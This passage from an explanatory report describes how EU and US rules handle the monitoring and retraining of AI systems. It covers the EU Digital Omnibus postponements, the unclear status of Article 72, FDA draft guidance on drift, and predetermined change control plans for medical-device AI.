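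The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July, keeps the requirement that each provider have a written monitoring plan and obliges the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. It also postpones the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements those systems must meet. Both now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

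The postponement does not mention Article 72, so its current status is unclear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in one group of regulated products. But the rule that makes those products high-risk does not apply until 2028, so the duty seems to have little practical effect before then.

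The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices, but its documents specifically about drift are advisory. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is labelled "Not for Implementation". MedTech Dive reports that the draft addresses monitoring after release because models may become less accurate over time. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority topics. Yoo and Bailey report in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that the agency has also asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use, with a deadline of 1 December 2025.

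US rules are more specific about retraining. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and the performance it must maintain. Changes within an authorised plan need no new submission if the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA published final, non-binding guidance on these plans in August 2025. A hospital supplier could therefore get advance approval to retrain its sepsis model, if the plan covers the change and the retrained model meets the plan's performance requirements.
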